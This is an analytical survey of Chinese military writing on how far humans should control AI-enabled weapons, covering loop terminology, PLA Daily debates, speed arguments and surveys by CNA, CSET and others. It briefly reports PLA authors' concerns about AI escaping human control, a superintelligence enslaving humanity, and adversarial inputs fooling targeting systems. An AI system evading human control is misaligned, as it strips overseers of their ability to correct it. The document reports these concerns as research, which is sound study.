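# The Chinese military debate on human control of intelligent weapons, dehumanisation and killing as a game

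## Who takes part in this debate, and how should their writings be read?

Since about 2017, Chinese officers, military scientists and defence commentators have argued in print over how far people should control weapons that use artificial intelligence (AI) to find, choose or attack targets. Nearly all treat such weapons as central to future war, but they disagree about which decisions a machine may take. Some also worry that fighting through machines will numb people to killing, endanger civilians and make governments more willing to go to war. Outsiders see only part of this argument, because the Chinese military keeps its doctrine and weapons plans secret. Most of what they see comes from newspapers and journals that the Communist Party controls.

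### The army, its newspaper and its schools

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, answers to the Communist Party. Its orders come from the Central Military Commission, a Party body that Xi Jinping chairs and that normally has seven members. According to Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, purges had reduced the commission by August 2026 to only Xi and Zhang Shengmin, a career discipline inspector who has never commanded troops in the field.

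Much of the debate has run in PLA Daily (*Jiefangjun Bao*), the official newspaper of the Central Military Commission, published since 1956. The paper calls itself the Party's mouthpiece in the armed forces, and no outside board or regulator can overrule the military's political authorities on what it prints, according to State Media Monitor's profile, *People's Liberation Army Daily*. Military rules require units down to the squad to subscribe, so the paper reaches ordinary soldiers as well as staff officers. Its "Military Forum" page carries essays by selected military authors on how war is changing. Dahm (2020), in *Chinese Debates on the Military Utility of Artificial Intelligence*, treated that page as a place where outsiders can watch a consensus forming.

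Many of the writers work at PLA institutes. The Academy of Military Sciences is the PLA's highest research body for military science and publishes *The Science of Military Strategy*, a standard work on how the PLA expects to fight. The National Defense University trains senior officers. The similarly named National University of Defense Technology trains engineers and does technical research. Two of its scientists, Zhang and Yang, published a PLA-funded study of the ethics of lethal autonomous weapons in 2021, which Metcalf discusses in *The PRC considers military AI ethics* (2022). Other writers work outside these three institutions. Iida's *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs* quotes teachers at the infantry, armoured and naval engineering schools, and an engineer at a large electronics company.

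### Intelligent warfare

The subject of this debate is officially called intelligent warfare (*zhinenghua zhanzheng*, also translated "intelligentized warfare"). On 18 October 2017 Xi told the Party's 19th congress that the PLA would "accelerate the development of military intelligentization", a wider term that covers every military use of AI. The Ukrainian journalist Сизов (2026) reported in *Китайські військові підтверджують провідну роль штучного інтелекту у майбутніх війнах* that Xi called for more defence uses of AI and autonomous technology in July 2026.

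*The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (Pollpeter and Kerrigan, 2021) describes how PLA theorists divide the history of war into stages, with intelligent warfare following mechanised and "informatised" warfare. In mechanised war, machines replaced human strength, and the range, mobility and destructive power of tanks, ships and aircraft mattered most. Informatised war began to take over in the 1990s. Networks linked those machines, and armies tried to win by gathering information and denying it to the enemy. In intelligent war, AI does work that information systems only helped people do. For example, where an informatised headquarters might show a commander the positions of enemy ships, an intelligent one might also propose which to attack first, and with what.

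Chinese military writers disagree about how sharply intelligent warfare will break with earlier warfare. Iida quotes Li Shijiang and colleagues at the National Defense University, who compare AI with gunpowder and the steam engine. Ren Zehua and Jing Bing of the Army Infantry College call intelligent warfare "the highest form of informatized warfare", which makes it sound far less like a revolution. The disagreement has some bearing on human control, because the commander's job need not change much if AI is only a better information system, while a revolution could call that job into question too.

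Translations differ on how far warfare had already changed. In the English edition of its 2019 defence white paper, the Chinese government wrote that war was evolving towards informatised warfare, with intelligent warfare "on the horizon". Dahm translates the Chinese text as saying that informatised warfare is itself evolving and that the first signs of intelligent warfare are appearing. In either version, those writing in 2019 and 2020 were mostly discussing a kind of war that nobody had yet fought.

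Much of this writing takes a Marxist view of history. *把握军事智能化发展时与势*, an October 2026 PLA Daily article on the state of military intelligentization, opens with Friedrich Engels's remark that new technology, once armies use it, forces changes in how they fight, often against their commanders' will. This remark is awkward for those who want commanders to stay in charge of intelligent weapons.

### The decision cycle and the loop

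Chinese authors are fond of an American model of combat, John Boyd's cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting (the "OODA loop"). A radar crew, for example, detects an aircraft, identifies it as hostile, decides to fire and launches a missile. The side that completes the cycle faster leaves the other reacting to a situation that has already changed. According to Dahm, Chinese authors see the decision as the bottleneck, and Pollpeter and Kerrigan found some who expect AI to shorten it from seconds to milliseconds or less. Much of the argument over human control starts from the fact that no person can consider and approve an attack in a millisecond.

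Writers in China and the West describe the degree of control by saying where a person stands in relation to this loop:

- With a human in the loop (*ren zai huilu*), a person must approve each attack: a drone finds a truck and waits until its operator presses the button.
- With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it: a ship's gun fires at incoming missiles unless an officer switches it off.
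- With a human out of the loop, nobody can step in: a drone flies into an area with its radio link cut, picks out a vehicle and destroys it.

The three labels are rough. In *Controlling Command*, written for the US National Defense University, Giordano and Annett (2026) place them on a spectrum and also ask which tasks a person controls and when. An officer who chooses the area and time of an attack, but not the individual targets, has real control but fits none of the labels neatly. PLA Daily writers use the same three labels and, according to Lim, describe commanders who give the machine limited freedom and keep the authority to intervene.

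### The legal terms

The debate also borrows from the law of war, especially the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that China joined in 1983. Distinction is the rule that attackers may aim only at combatants and military objects, so a gunner may fire at a tank parked in a village but not at the villagers. Collateral damage is incidental harm to civilians from an attack on a military target, as when the exploding tank injures a family next door. Such harm can be lawful, but the rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. For example, it forbids flattening an occupied block of flats to kill one sentry.

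Chinese authors do not always use the standard legal terms. In Metcalf's translation, Zhang and Yang describe one dilemma of "algorithmic differentiation" and another of "military needs and collateral damage". These are recognisably the legal principles of distinction and proportionality, presented as problems for a machine.

### Military ethics as a political subject

Metcalf describes military ethics in the PLA as a subject that the Party directs, rooted in Marxist ethics and Xi's own thought and meant to produce a strong and loyal army. This differs from what a Western reader probably expects, which is just-war theory, the treatment of prisoners and perhaps the duty to refuse an unlawful order. Writers on the subject seldom discuss ethics for its own sake. They want soldiers with the "Four Haves" (martial spirit, martial skills, courage and moral character) and hold up models such as Lei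 Feng, a soldier whom the Party celebrates for his selflessness. They also complain about recruits who care too much for individuality, money and their mobile phones.

A 2016 book that Metcalf quotes lists high-tech weapons development, relations with civilians and the law of war among the questions that military ethics has to settle. But this ethics starts from obedience to the Party, which is hard to reconcile with a weapon that acts on its own.

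Surprisingly, Metcalf found that none of the PLA sources he discussed on the ethics of AI mentioned the Party. One author who wanted humans to control firing based the argument on the law of war instead. Metcalf suggests that the writers may take the Party's role for granted. Another reason may be that they rely heavily on foreign research, which does not mention the Party at all.

### How to read an indirect text

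Metcalf's most useful advice is about how to read that reliance on foreigners. A PLA researcher who thinks the army should worry about who answers for an autonomous weapon's mistakes will rarely say so outright, because recommending policy is the Party's prerogative and the PLA's own plans are state secrets. Instead, the researcher summarises Western scholars who worry about the problem and leaves colleagues to draw the conclusion. Every reference in Zhang and Yang's article was to a publication from outside China.

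The habit extends beyond AI. CSIS's *Original Source*, a page of translated PLA Daily material, includes a piece by a researcher at the Academy of Military Sciences on Russia's failings in Ukraine, among them poor battlefield awareness and underdeveloped automation of weapons. A reader may suspect that the author also had the PLA in mind but cannot be sure, and a determined reader can find a hidden warning in any literature review. A Chinese article on civilians killed by American drones may be a caution to the PLA or an attack on the United States. To guard against over-reading, Metcalf suggests comparing several sources and asking why an author raises one issue and leaves out another.

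The Party vets what military newspapers print, but this does not make an article policy. Dahm calls such essays "far from authoritative guidance", though they carry the military establishment's tacit endorsement, and he insists that PLA authors really do contradict one another. Lim puts more weight on the endorsement, noting that nothing appears in PLA Daily without institutional authorisation. The two views are more compatible than they seem, since Dahm is mainly describing individual essays and Lim a body of more than 145,000 articles. A single essay shows what the editors were willing to print, but a claim they have printed for eight years is one the institution has committed itself to. Lim cautions that neither shows what officers privately believe.

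Lim also treats silence as evidence of what the PLA allows itself to say. PLA Daily's authors often write about the quality of AI training data, and they also write about officers who file false reports. In the articles Lim searched, no author linked the two by asking whether purges that frighten officers into false reporting will spoil the data. Perhaps nobody has seen the connection, or nobody is able to print it.

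Editors sometimes publish both sides of a disagreement. In March 2021 PLA Daily ran a column titled "In Future Wars, Will 'Unmanned' Take the Leading Role?" Liang expected unmanned systems to eventually do nearly all the fighting, with very few human casualties. Hong answered that humans must keep the "right to fire". The column ended without a verdict. Metcalf infers that the PLA, and by extension the Party, had not settled on a position. That is plausible, but a staged debate is also a way to teach, and Metcalf calls such exchanges "regimented". The column is therefore better evidence of which opinions were permissible in 2021 than of a split in the high command.

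In January 2026 Xi signed new rules on how the PLA produces military theory (Xinhua, *Xi signs order to promulgate regulations on military theory work*, 2026), and they took effect on 1 March. The PLA has not released the full text, but Tang (2026), in *PLA Reshapes Military Theory Development System for Future Warfare*, pieced together the contents from official statements and a series on PLA Daily's Military Forum page. Research projects are now reviewed, supervised and evaluated from proposal to acceptance, with Party committees in overall charge, although the rules also encourage exchanges with civilian experts. Articles from late 2026 may therefore reflect assigned tasks more often than articles from 2019 did.

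### Is there an official ethics policy?

In 2022 Metcalf found no publicly available PLA policy on the ethics of military AI. None had come to light by early December 2026, though a few official texts address related issues. Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026) reports that in March 2026 a defence ministry spokesman, Jiang Bin, said all relevant weapon systems must be under human control. He was answering a journalist's question about the American military's demands on AI companies, and his answer was too general to guide an officer's decisions. A month later the government issued the final trial version of MIIT's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, which require companies, universities and other organisations that create AI systems to have ethics committees review them. China therefore has a published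 procedure for the ethics of AI development in general but, as far as outsiders can tell, no equivalent for the PLA's use of weapons.

The gap may be deliberate. Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson (2026), in *China and the Ethics of Military AI*, mapped official, military and academic writing and identified strategic ambiguity as one of its defining principles. This ambiguity lets China take part in international talks while keeping its military options open.

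### The CNA survey

Without a policy to read, researchers have counted and sorted articles instead. Pollpeter and Kerrigan's survey for CNA, an American research organisation, is an early and useful example because it covers the ethical arguments as well as the military ones. They searched for "intelligent warfare" and "military intelligentization" in Chinese media from the day of Xi's 2017 speech to 1 December 2020, and sorted the 52 articles they found by theme. The articles came from six outlets with ties to the Party, the government or the PLA, with 69 per cent from PLA Daily. Authors at the Academy of Military Sciences wrote more than a quarter of the articles. Cooperation between humans and machines came up in 34 articles, and ethical issues came up in only 11.

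Pollpeter and Kerrigan acknowledge the main limits of their sources, which are media outlets rather than research journals. The opinions in them may not reflect official policy or match the technology that the PLA is building. Some of the findings also rest on few articles. Pollpeter and Kerrigan cite three for the claim that Chinese authors fear numbness towards killing, and one for the comparison with video games. Their search would also have missed an essay on the morality of drone strikes that used neither search phrase. At least one reference is wrong, as the note for an article that seems to demand human control throughout the decision cycle cites a 1998 essay on Chinese migrants.

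The survey also stops before the war in Ukraine and the chatbots released from 2022 onwards. Later samples are larger or more specialised. Researchers at CSET, a Georgetown University centre, used 59 journal articles from 2020 to 2022 to study the obstacles that Chinese experts see to military AI. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) draws on more than 100 articles from 16 PLA-affiliated journals, published between January 2024 and July 2025. These journals are written for specialists, so a difference between these findings and CNA's could as easily come from the type of publication as from a shift in opinion.

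## How much human control do Chinese military writers want?

Nearly all Chinese military writers who discuss the question want people to control intelligent weapons. But by control they may mean anything from an officer approving every shot to a general only picking the objective. In their CNA survey, Pollpeter and Kerrigan found that some authors wanted people in control throughout the decision cycle, while others wanted people to command from the top and give machines wide autonomy in the field. A minority expected war to become too fast for people to stay in the loop.

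That minority is easy to misread because a writer may expect machines to take over without wanting them to. A contributor to PLA Daily (7 May 2020) wrote that human supervision might weaken greatly or even disappear, from tactics up to strategic decisions, but called this "autonomy risk" and listed it among the dangers of military AI. A reader could reasonably group this contributor either with those who expect machines to take over or with those who want people to stay involved.

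### Control at every step or only at the top

A person who controls the whole decision cycle is in the loop by definition. The CNA survey is weak evidence that Chinese military writers want this, because its faulty reference makes one article that takes this position impossible to trace. Zhang and Yang, the scientists at the National University of Defense Technology, take a similar position. In Metcalf's translation, they call a combination of humans and machines "the current optimal weapon system", because it keeps the safety and stability of human judgement along with the advantages of automation. Metcalf equates this with "meaningful human control", the demand of many states and campaigners that a person understand and be able to direct each use of force. But their statement is weaker than that, because a human on the loop would also satisfy it, and the word "current" allows for a different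 conclusion once machines improve.

Metcalf expected the PLA as a whole to reason in much the same way. In 2022 its doctrine did not accept that an operator might give up control to a weapon, but Metcalf thought it would be surprising if the PLA refused such weapons once it had worked out how to control them.

Writers in the middle say more about how people and machines would divide the work. An article in PLA Daily (2023) discusses crewed and uncrewed craft fighting together. Each task has a starting state, an end state and limits on what happens in between. Within those limits, the uncrewed craft keeps formation, avoids threats and carries out the crewed craft's orders with relative autonomy. The author complains that existing machines have too little autonomy for a fierce and fast-changing fight. A pilot who sends a drone ahead on these terms is on the loop for the flying, but the passage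 leaves unclear whether the pilot must also approve a missile launch.

Two PLA Daily articles from early 2022, both summarised by Kerrigan, Herlevi and Pollpeter (2022) in *The China AI and Autonomy Report*, put people on the loop more explicitly. "Human-on-the-Loop: The Development Trend of Intelligentized Command Systems" describes the human in the loop as an intermediate stage and predicts that technology will drive militaries past it. In the other article, a researcher at the PLA Naval Research Academy gives people a role in developing the technology and in planning and carrying out operations. According to CNA, the researcher wants people to be able to monitor the machines, step in, and judge the results. The researcher also proposes incentives to keep operators in the service and a training programme with extra courses on AI. Training matters for control because operators who cannot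 tell that a machine has gone wrong will not know when to stop it.

Civilian scholars have used a similar standard. Tsinghua CISS, a security-studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, wrote in a definition of intelligent weapons that people should keep the necessary ability to intervene at higher levels of autonomy. This means having a human on the loop, who can intervene but does not have to approve each attack.

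Labels such as "out of the loop" are hard to apply when people make decisions higher up the chain of command. Iida found PLA writers who expect unmanned systems to fight at the front while people move back to strategy and the command of campaigns, where officers and AI will make decisions together. A general who approves a campaign plan does not approve the individual attacks in it, so people could command the whole war even if every drone operated with humans out of the loop.

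General statements about the importance of people don't show how much human control a writer wants either. Pollpeter and Loomis (2022) described two articles in the same June issue of *China AI and Autonomy Report*. One drew on Mosaic Warfare, a project of the Pentagon's research agency, and predicted that self-organising systems of humans and machines would characterise future war. The other relayed Xi's view that humans, not machines, are the decisive factor. An officer could agree with both and still let a missile choose which ship to hit.

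### Liang and Hong

In the PLA Daily column of 30 March 2021, Liang used history to support the forecast of unmanned wars with very few casualties. Liang argued that people have always tried to improve their military capabilities and that making weapons intelligent is one more step.

Hong replied that war will need people at every stage, because people design the systems, start the war and command the operations. In Hong's view, more intelligent equipment increases the demand for high-level commanders, so "combat control must be manned" even when the fighting is unmanned. Hong also described ethics as the foundation of the modern law of war and recounted the many civilian deaths from American drone strikes in Southwest Asia. Hong argued that fighting at a distance makes it easier to decide on war and weakens moral restraint on the battlefield, so people must hold the "right to fire" and make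 unmanned weapons operate as intended.

The two views are compatible, although Metcalf calls them nearly polar opposites. Liang predicts that machines will do the fighting, while Hong argues that humans should control it. An army could satisfy both by sending only machines to the front and requiring an officer to approve each shot. Liang's forecast is consistent with a human in, on or out of the loop, although it fits the last best. Hong's "right to fire" most naturally means a human in the loop, but an officer could also make a weapon operate as intended by writing its rules in advance, without anyone approving each shot.

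Liang's argument rests on the trend of machines taking over more and more of the work of war, which does not show that they will also take over the decision to kill. The promise of few casualties is even weaker, because it assumes that both sides send machines and that the machines fight away from towns. If only one side has machines, the other side's soldiers can still be killed.

Hong's main example counts against Hong's conclusion. Crews flew the American drones by remote control and people decided on the strikes, so leaving the right to fire with humans was not enough to save the civilians who died.

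Neither writer, as Metcalf reports them, says what a drone should do if it has found a missile launcher and the enemy then jams its radio link. This case makes the question hard because the drone must let the launcher go if only a person may decide to fire, but if it may fire anyway, people gave up that decision before take-off. The writers also don't say how long an officer would have to decide.

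### The argument from speed

Seven weeks later the same newspaper carried figures on how short that time had become. In PLA Daily (2021), on 18 May, Li Shihua, Zhang Zhichang and Cao Xinhu compared the length of the decision cycle in five wars:

| War | Length of the decision cycle |
|---|---|
| Gulf War, 1991 | about 3 days |
| Kosovo, 1999 | about 3 hours |
| Afghanistan, 2001 | 19 minutes |
| Iraq, 2003 | 10 minutes |
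| Nagorno-Karabakh, 2020 | near real time |

By these figures, the cycle became 432 times shorter between 1991 and 2003. Li, Zhang and Cao conclude that war is entering an age of instant kills, in which decisions based only on a commander's experience are too slow. They expect combat time scales to reach microseconds and nanoseconds.

The series is less reliable than it looks, because Li and two co-authors give no source for it and do not define what they timed. Planning a day of air strikes across a whole country takes longer than attacking one lorry, however good the computers are. The last entry concerns drones that combined reconnaissance and attack, so nobody had to pass the target to another aircraft. But people still operated these drones, and crews on the ground released the weapons from Azerbaijan's Turkish-made Bayraktars. An army can therefore come close to real time with a person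 in the loop. Wang and colleagues note that even in the later war in Ukraine, people still operate most drones manually.

Li, Zhang and Cao sort intelligent weapons by what a person gives the machine: set rules, a commander's intention or, for the most advanced, a general concept of the operation within which the weapon regulates its own actions. They do not conclude that people should give up control, and they warn that machine-learning systems are "black boxes" with blind spots that people cannot predict, and that risk rises with autonomy. Commanders, they write, will also have to exercise more exact control at the key moments of a battle, with incomplete intelligence and unclear rules of engagement. They consider people too slow and machines too risky, but do not say which danger an army should accept. Their article fits a human on the loop better than the other two positions, but it contains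 no rule about who approves an attack.

The contributor who described "autonomy risk" in PLA Daily a year earlier had explained why an army might give up control even if it saw the danger. No great power dares to fall behind, so each adopts systems that it cannot fully trust. The contributor calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by acting selfishly whatever the other does, although both would be better off if they held back. For example, two armies might both be safer if officers approved every attack, but an army that drops the approval can fire first, and its opponent, knowing this, has a reason to drop it too. This argument is more serious than the table of wars because it depends only on being faster than the enemy, so it would apply even if the cycle still took three days.

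### What approval means when time is short

An officer who has three days to decide can request another photograph of the target. Ten minutes may be enough to consult a lawyer. In ten seconds, the officer can do little more than accept or reject the machine's recommendation, and people need about a fifth of a second just to react to a flash of light.

Large numbers of weapons have the same effect. Wang and colleagues cite a January 2026 report on Chinese state television that a single operator could control more than 200 drones in tests by the National University of Defense Technology. If each of 200 drones proposed one target every ten minutes, the operator would have three seconds for each proposal, or 0.3 seconds if each drone proposed one target a minute. The operator might press a button for every attack, and so meet the definition of being in the loop, without having judged any of them.

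The alternative is to approve attacks earlier and in groups. An officer might authorise a swarm to attack any armoured vehicle north of a river until noon, while keeping the power to recall it. The officer makes a real decision and can take an hour over it, but the approval covers a class of targets, including some that nobody has yet seen. If an ambulance stops beside one of the vehicles at half past eleven, the swarm could hit it. Writers who call this human control are describing a human on the loop, who is out of the loop whenever the radio link fails.

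Not every attack is urgent, however. A ship's crew may have seconds to stop an incoming missile, but an officer who wants to destroy a bridge can wait. And if AI finds a target in one minute instead of sixty, the commander can spend ten minutes checking it and still finish far sooner. Wang and colleagues point out that existing systems are better suited to finding and classifying targets than to tactical decisions, which suggests that much of the time saved will come before anyone has to decide. The argument from speed is therefore strong for missile defence and fights between machines but weak for planned attacks on buildings or people, a distinction Li, Zhang and Cao do not make.

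### Counting the promises of human command

Lim examined whether PLA Daily's insistence on human command has weakened as its interest in AI has grown. From a collection of more than 145,000 of the newspaper's articles, dated January 2018 to June 2026, Lim selected about 57,000 that dealt with AI, command or Party control and searched their full text for combinations of Chinese keywords and nearby phrases. An article counted as affirming the commander's authority if it placed the final decision, or responsibility for it, with a person, in words such as "the commander decides" or "human-in-the-loop".

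Lim found 45 articles affirming human authority in 2018 and 153 in 2025, an increase of about 19 per cent a year. Over the same period, articles that mentioned AI, intelligentization or unmanned systems rose from 967 to 2,513, or about 15 per cent a year. For every hundred articles that mentioned these subjects, the number affirming human authority rose from 4.7 to 6.1.

The increase from 45 articles to 153 looks smaller when compared with the growth in the newspaper's coverage of AI and command. According to the caption in War on the Rocks, the American security magazine that published Lim's essay, both figures are subsets of the articles on that subject. Articles linking AI to command roughly tripled between 2018 and 2025, so the share affirming the commander's authority rose only slightly. This supports Lim's finding that the PLA has not revised its stated position, but it is weaker evidence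 that the PLA has become more insistent.

Lim describes the numbers as a measure of how often the paper frames the issue in certain ways, not as a close reading of each article. They cannot show whether an author wants humans in, on or out of the loop, because a commander who chooses the area and leaves the targets to the machine still "decides", as does one who approves each shot. The method may also misclassify some articles, because an author who calls the human in the loop a passing stage, as one did in 2022, has to use the phrase.

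The remaining 2,360 articles from 2025 do not necessarily disagree, since many may mention AI or drones only in passing. Lim found almost no support in the newspaper for replacing commanders with AI. Machine command is therefore not the newspaper's stated position, but this finding leaves open what a weapon should be allowed to do after a commander has given the order.

### Three articles in 24 days

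Between 31 December 2024 and 23 January 2025, PLA Daily printed three articles that show how much variety such counts can hide.

The first article drew foreign attention as a warning against relying on AI. The Star's *China’s military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025) quotes its description of AI as a "tool guided by human judgment" that cannot replace people because it lacks self-awareness. But The Week's *Chinese military afraid of AI missteps* (2025) also reports that the article favours having humans plan and AI execute, which is a looser arrangement than the headlines suggest. A cruise missile already executes a human plan when it flies by itself to a target that people have chosen. If executing the plan includes choosing the target, people can do all the planning and still be out of the loop when the weapon strikes. The article clearly supports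 human command, but it is unclear whether it supports keeping a human in the loop.

Three weeks later, on 21 January, Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng of the National Defense University considered artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human intelligence, in "Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI". Hu had been chief designer of the PLA's first large computer war-gaming system. The article consists largely of questions, including whether people can give such a system the authority to fire. Rong and Hu write that withholding this authority would sharply reduce the system's value as a deterrent, presumably because an enemy would know that the weapons had to wait for a person, but that granting it would mean a machine decides who lives and who dies.

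Rong and Hu conclude that AI must stay under human control. They argue that people might misuse it on impulse and that a system trained by people will never be free of bias. These are good reasons to want oversight, but they do not show that oversight would work. Rong and Hu also cite the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who said he had never seen a less intelligent thing control a more intelligent one. If Hinton's remark holds for AGI, keeping a person in the loop may not keep the system under control. Rong and Hu present a choice between full oversight, with a human in the loop, and complete autonomy, with the human out of it. They reject complete autonomy but do not specify what should replace it, and they do not discuss the human on the loop, which other PLA writers offer as the compromise.

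The third article, published two days later, is by Gao and Chen, who serve in an air defence brigade of the Eastern Theater Command, which faces Taiwan. In Wang and colleagues' translation, it proposes an "order-dispatch" model of attack, which works rather like an app that assigns deliveries to couriers. Headquarters issues a list of targets in real time, without choosing the weapons beforehand. Software estimates how well each available weapon could strike the targets and what damage to expect, then assigns the attacks and coordinates the fire, "autonomously closing the kill chain" (the series of steps from finding a target to striking it).

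Gao and Chen call this software a decision-support system, which implies that a person makes the decisions. People could also compile the target list, in which case they would have approved the targets in advance. But the passage describes no human role in the steps that follow. Of the three articles, this one comes closest to describing a system with the human out of the loop, and it is the only one by officers of a combat unit.

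### The specialists and their swarms

Wang and colleagues found much more writing of this practical kind in the specialist journals and military press of 2024 and 2025. Most of the research concerned weapons, cooperation between weapons and faster kill chains. Major General Zeng Haiqing of the Henan Provincial Military District described cheap drones, ground vehicles and underwater craft that divide the work among themselves and overwhelm the enemy by numbers. Pei, Shi and Huo, at the National University of Defense Technology, expected clusters of unmanned systems to become the "main actors" in warfare. Wang and colleagues infer from the range of missions in the technical papers that the PLA expects swarms to fight swarms, which would take complex coordination without continuous human oversight. A person who checked on such a swarm occasionally might still count as on the loop.

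Other writers in the same sample focus on the user. Liu Kui of the Nanjing Army Command College wrote that AI models cannot take responsibility for actions, so the people who use them must ask suitable questions, understand the models' limits and establish who is accountable. In June 2025 PLA Daily compared new equipment to a violin that depends on its player. Liu's advice and the violin comparison both suit a human in the loop who chooses among options that software has prepared, but neither writer specifies who must approve an attack. Wang and colleagues found little discussion of AI escaping human control, a possibility that had worried Rong and Hu.

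Technical papers are poor evidence of how much human control their authors want. An engineer explaining how thirty drones can avoid colliding has no reason to mention the officer who sent them, so a paper may omit human approval only because it was outside the engineer's task. Wang and colleagues could also obtain only abstracts or summaries of some papers. The swarms were also largely hypothetical. In PLA publications up to July 2025, Wang and colleagues found only conceptual discussion of using AI to shorten the decision cycle or make several machines fight together, and no evidence that the PLA had done either.

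## Why do they want a human in charge?

Chinese military writers give or imply four reasons for keeping people in charge of intelligent weapons. Communist doctrine holds that people decide wars, and the Party insists on controlling its army. Many writers also distrust the machines, or want somebody to answer for a wrongful killing. One article may contain several of these reasons, but they justify different amounts of control, and some would weaken if the machines improved.

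### People as the decisive factor

In 1938 Mao Zedong wrote in *On Protracted War* that weapons matter, but that "it is people, not things, that are decisive". The Communists had reason to believe this, because they were fighting a much better armed Japanese army. In their CNA survey, Pollpeter and Kerrigan found authors who still drew on Marxist and Maoist teaching to argue that people will decide wars however advanced AI becomes.

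Some writers say that people will always have to design, build and manage the machines. That will probably be true for a long time, but an engineer who wrote a missile's software two years ago has no say in which ship it targets. Others argue that war is a conflict between people, which one side wins by changing what the other is willing to do. This is a good reason for people to choose the aims of a war and decide when to stop, but it has little bearing on who should approve an attack on a radar station.

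The claim that machines cannot match human creativity is a stronger argument for human control in battle. Li Xu argued in 2019 that the PLA had beaten stronger enemies through flexible strategy and tactics, which intelligent machines could not imitate. Li wanted commanders at all levels to make decisions personally and thought total autonomy would be a disaster for humanity. Ma Rongsheng added that machines also lack political belief, heroism and daring.

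Unlike the other two claims, this one is a forecast about technology, and PLA Daily has also printed forecasts that contradict it. *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (Takagi, 2025) examined all of the roughly 370 military theory articles that the newspaper published in 2023, of which 132 dealt with military AI. Some writers expected people to rule the battlefield for the foreseeable future, because AI could approach human intelligence but not surpass it until a "technological singularity". Others expected AI to take over in phases. A commander would first ask a language model about similar wars in history, then have it draft whole operational plans, and eventually AI would dominate decisions from planning to combat. These writers noted that AI had outscored more than 90 per cent of candidates in the American bar exam, and they saw a good chance that it would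 surpass most commanders.

One of their examples bears directly on Li's argument. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players of the board game Go, learned from human games. Its successor AlphaZero learned only by playing against itself and beat AlphaGo. If AI could learn war the same way, it would not need the PLA's history. But AlphaZero could practise millions of times because the rules of Go are fixed and completely known, and nobody has a simulator of war that is nearly as accurate.

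The PLA may also keep the doctrine out of self-interest. Pollpeter and Kerrigan observe that the PLA has traditionally claimed an advantage in political indoctrination and the will to fight, and that widespread use of AI could make both matter less. The PLA employs many political officers, so it has reason to resist that conclusion regardless of how capable the machines are.

### The Party and the gun

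Mao also wrote in 1938 that the Party commands the gun and that "the gun must never be allowed to command the Party". Metcalf considers this principle the PLA's biggest difficulty with military AI. The Party demands absolute control of the army, but an autonomous weapon is by definition one that somebody has handed control to. Metcalf compares reconciling the two to squaring the circle.

There is little evidence that this worries the writers themselves. Metcalf's own sources leave the Party out, and Wang and colleagues found no PLA articles specifically about developing "politically reliable" AI. Meanwhile, civilian departments were regulating AI-generated content, with penalties for output that defamed the PLA. Wang and colleagues suggest that the PLA may take the political reliability of its own systems for granted.

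Lim found that PLA Daily's defence of human command used operational language well over 20 times as often as the language of Party control. Lim warns against overinterpreting this ratio, because professional responsibility and Party control are not separate in the PLA. An officer who defends the commander's authority against algorithms may also be defending it against political interference. Metcalf's explanation therefore rests mainly on what is known about the Party and less on what these authors wrote.

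Even if Metcalf is right about the motive, that does not mean a person must approve every attack. The Party controls its soldiers through orders, political officers, promotions and punishments, without approving every shot they fire. A machine cannot be motivated by promotion, but it also has no political ambitions and cannot refuse an order on grounds of conscience. In 1989 Xu Qinxian, commander of the 38th Army, refused to lead troops against the protesters in Beijing. Leaders who feared another such refusal more than a malfunction might prefer the machine.

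The Party would still need to know that nobody else could take over the weapon. Some of the Chinese experts surveyed in *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a CSET study (Bresnick 2024), worry that an enemy could gain control of military computer systems through a cyberattack. An officer with a working off switch would help, and so would better encryption.

China does appear to bar machines from command. In *Chinese scientists create and cage world’s first AI commander*, the journalist Stephen Chen described a "virtual commander" at the National Defense University's Joint Operations College. Scientists modelled it on human commanders, including their experience, personality and weaknesses, and it leads simulated wars. They confine it to the laboratory because China forbids AI to lead the armed forces. Such a ban would not stop a missile from choosing between two ships, because choosing a target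 is not leading the armed forces.

### Distrust of the machines

Doubts about whether AI works well enough are much easier to find. Bresnick analysed 59 articles on obstacles to military AI. People affiliated with the PLA wrote 20 of them, and defence industry engineers and researchers wrote 16. Many of the doubters therefore work for the organisations that would build or use the systems.

Their most specific complaint is about data. China has not fought a war for more than four decades, and its exercises lack the scale and intensity of combat. Experts at the Dalian Naval Academy wrote that the military keeps some of its data on paper and seldom digitises it. Even a war would not solve the problem, because enemies hide and deceive. Engineers often train a system to recognise tanks on pictures that people have labelled "tank". If some of those tanks were inflatable decoys, the system learns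 to identify decoys as tanks. Writers in Takagi's sample made a similar point about reconnaissance and intercepted messages, which arrive unlabelled and mix true and false information.

A system can also do well in tests and fail in the field. The experts in Bresnick's study say neural networks are vulnerable to "adversarial samples", inputs designed to cause mistakes, such as a pattern painted on a lorry to make it look like something else. They also say it is hard to tell military from civilian ships in crowded waters. In PLA Daily, Luo Fengqi wrote that AI can solve problems only within a specific range, so a new enemy tactic may defeat it. Lim cites another warning from the newspaper, that skewed training data could lead a model to direct fire at secondary targets.

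Some of this criticism is out of date. The complaint in 2023 that ChatGPT could give only random answers on military subjects outside its training data was about an early product, and language models have become far more capable since. But the PLA still has no recent war to learn from, and better models don't change that.

A risk list by Cai and colleagues at the Academy of Military Sciences (2019) shows that distrust includes more than a fear of malfunctions. Metcalf summarises the five ethical risks that they identified:

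- Designers must set rules for unmanned vehicles although "the power of choice is decided by the algorithm".
- Commercial AI systems may leak data about PLA personnel and reveal military weaknesses.
- The law does not settle who is accountable when an intelligent weapon destroys a civilian target by mistake.
- A superintelligence might develop a consciousness of its own and control or enslave humanity.
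- One side may fight with machines while the other still fights with people.

Improving the machines' performance would reduce only some of these risks, so Cai and colleagues would still have reasons to want human control. More accurate target recognition would mean fewer mistaken strikes on civilians, but better performance would not reduce the risk of a machine clever enough to enslave humanity. Better machines would also make a war against people even more one-sided.

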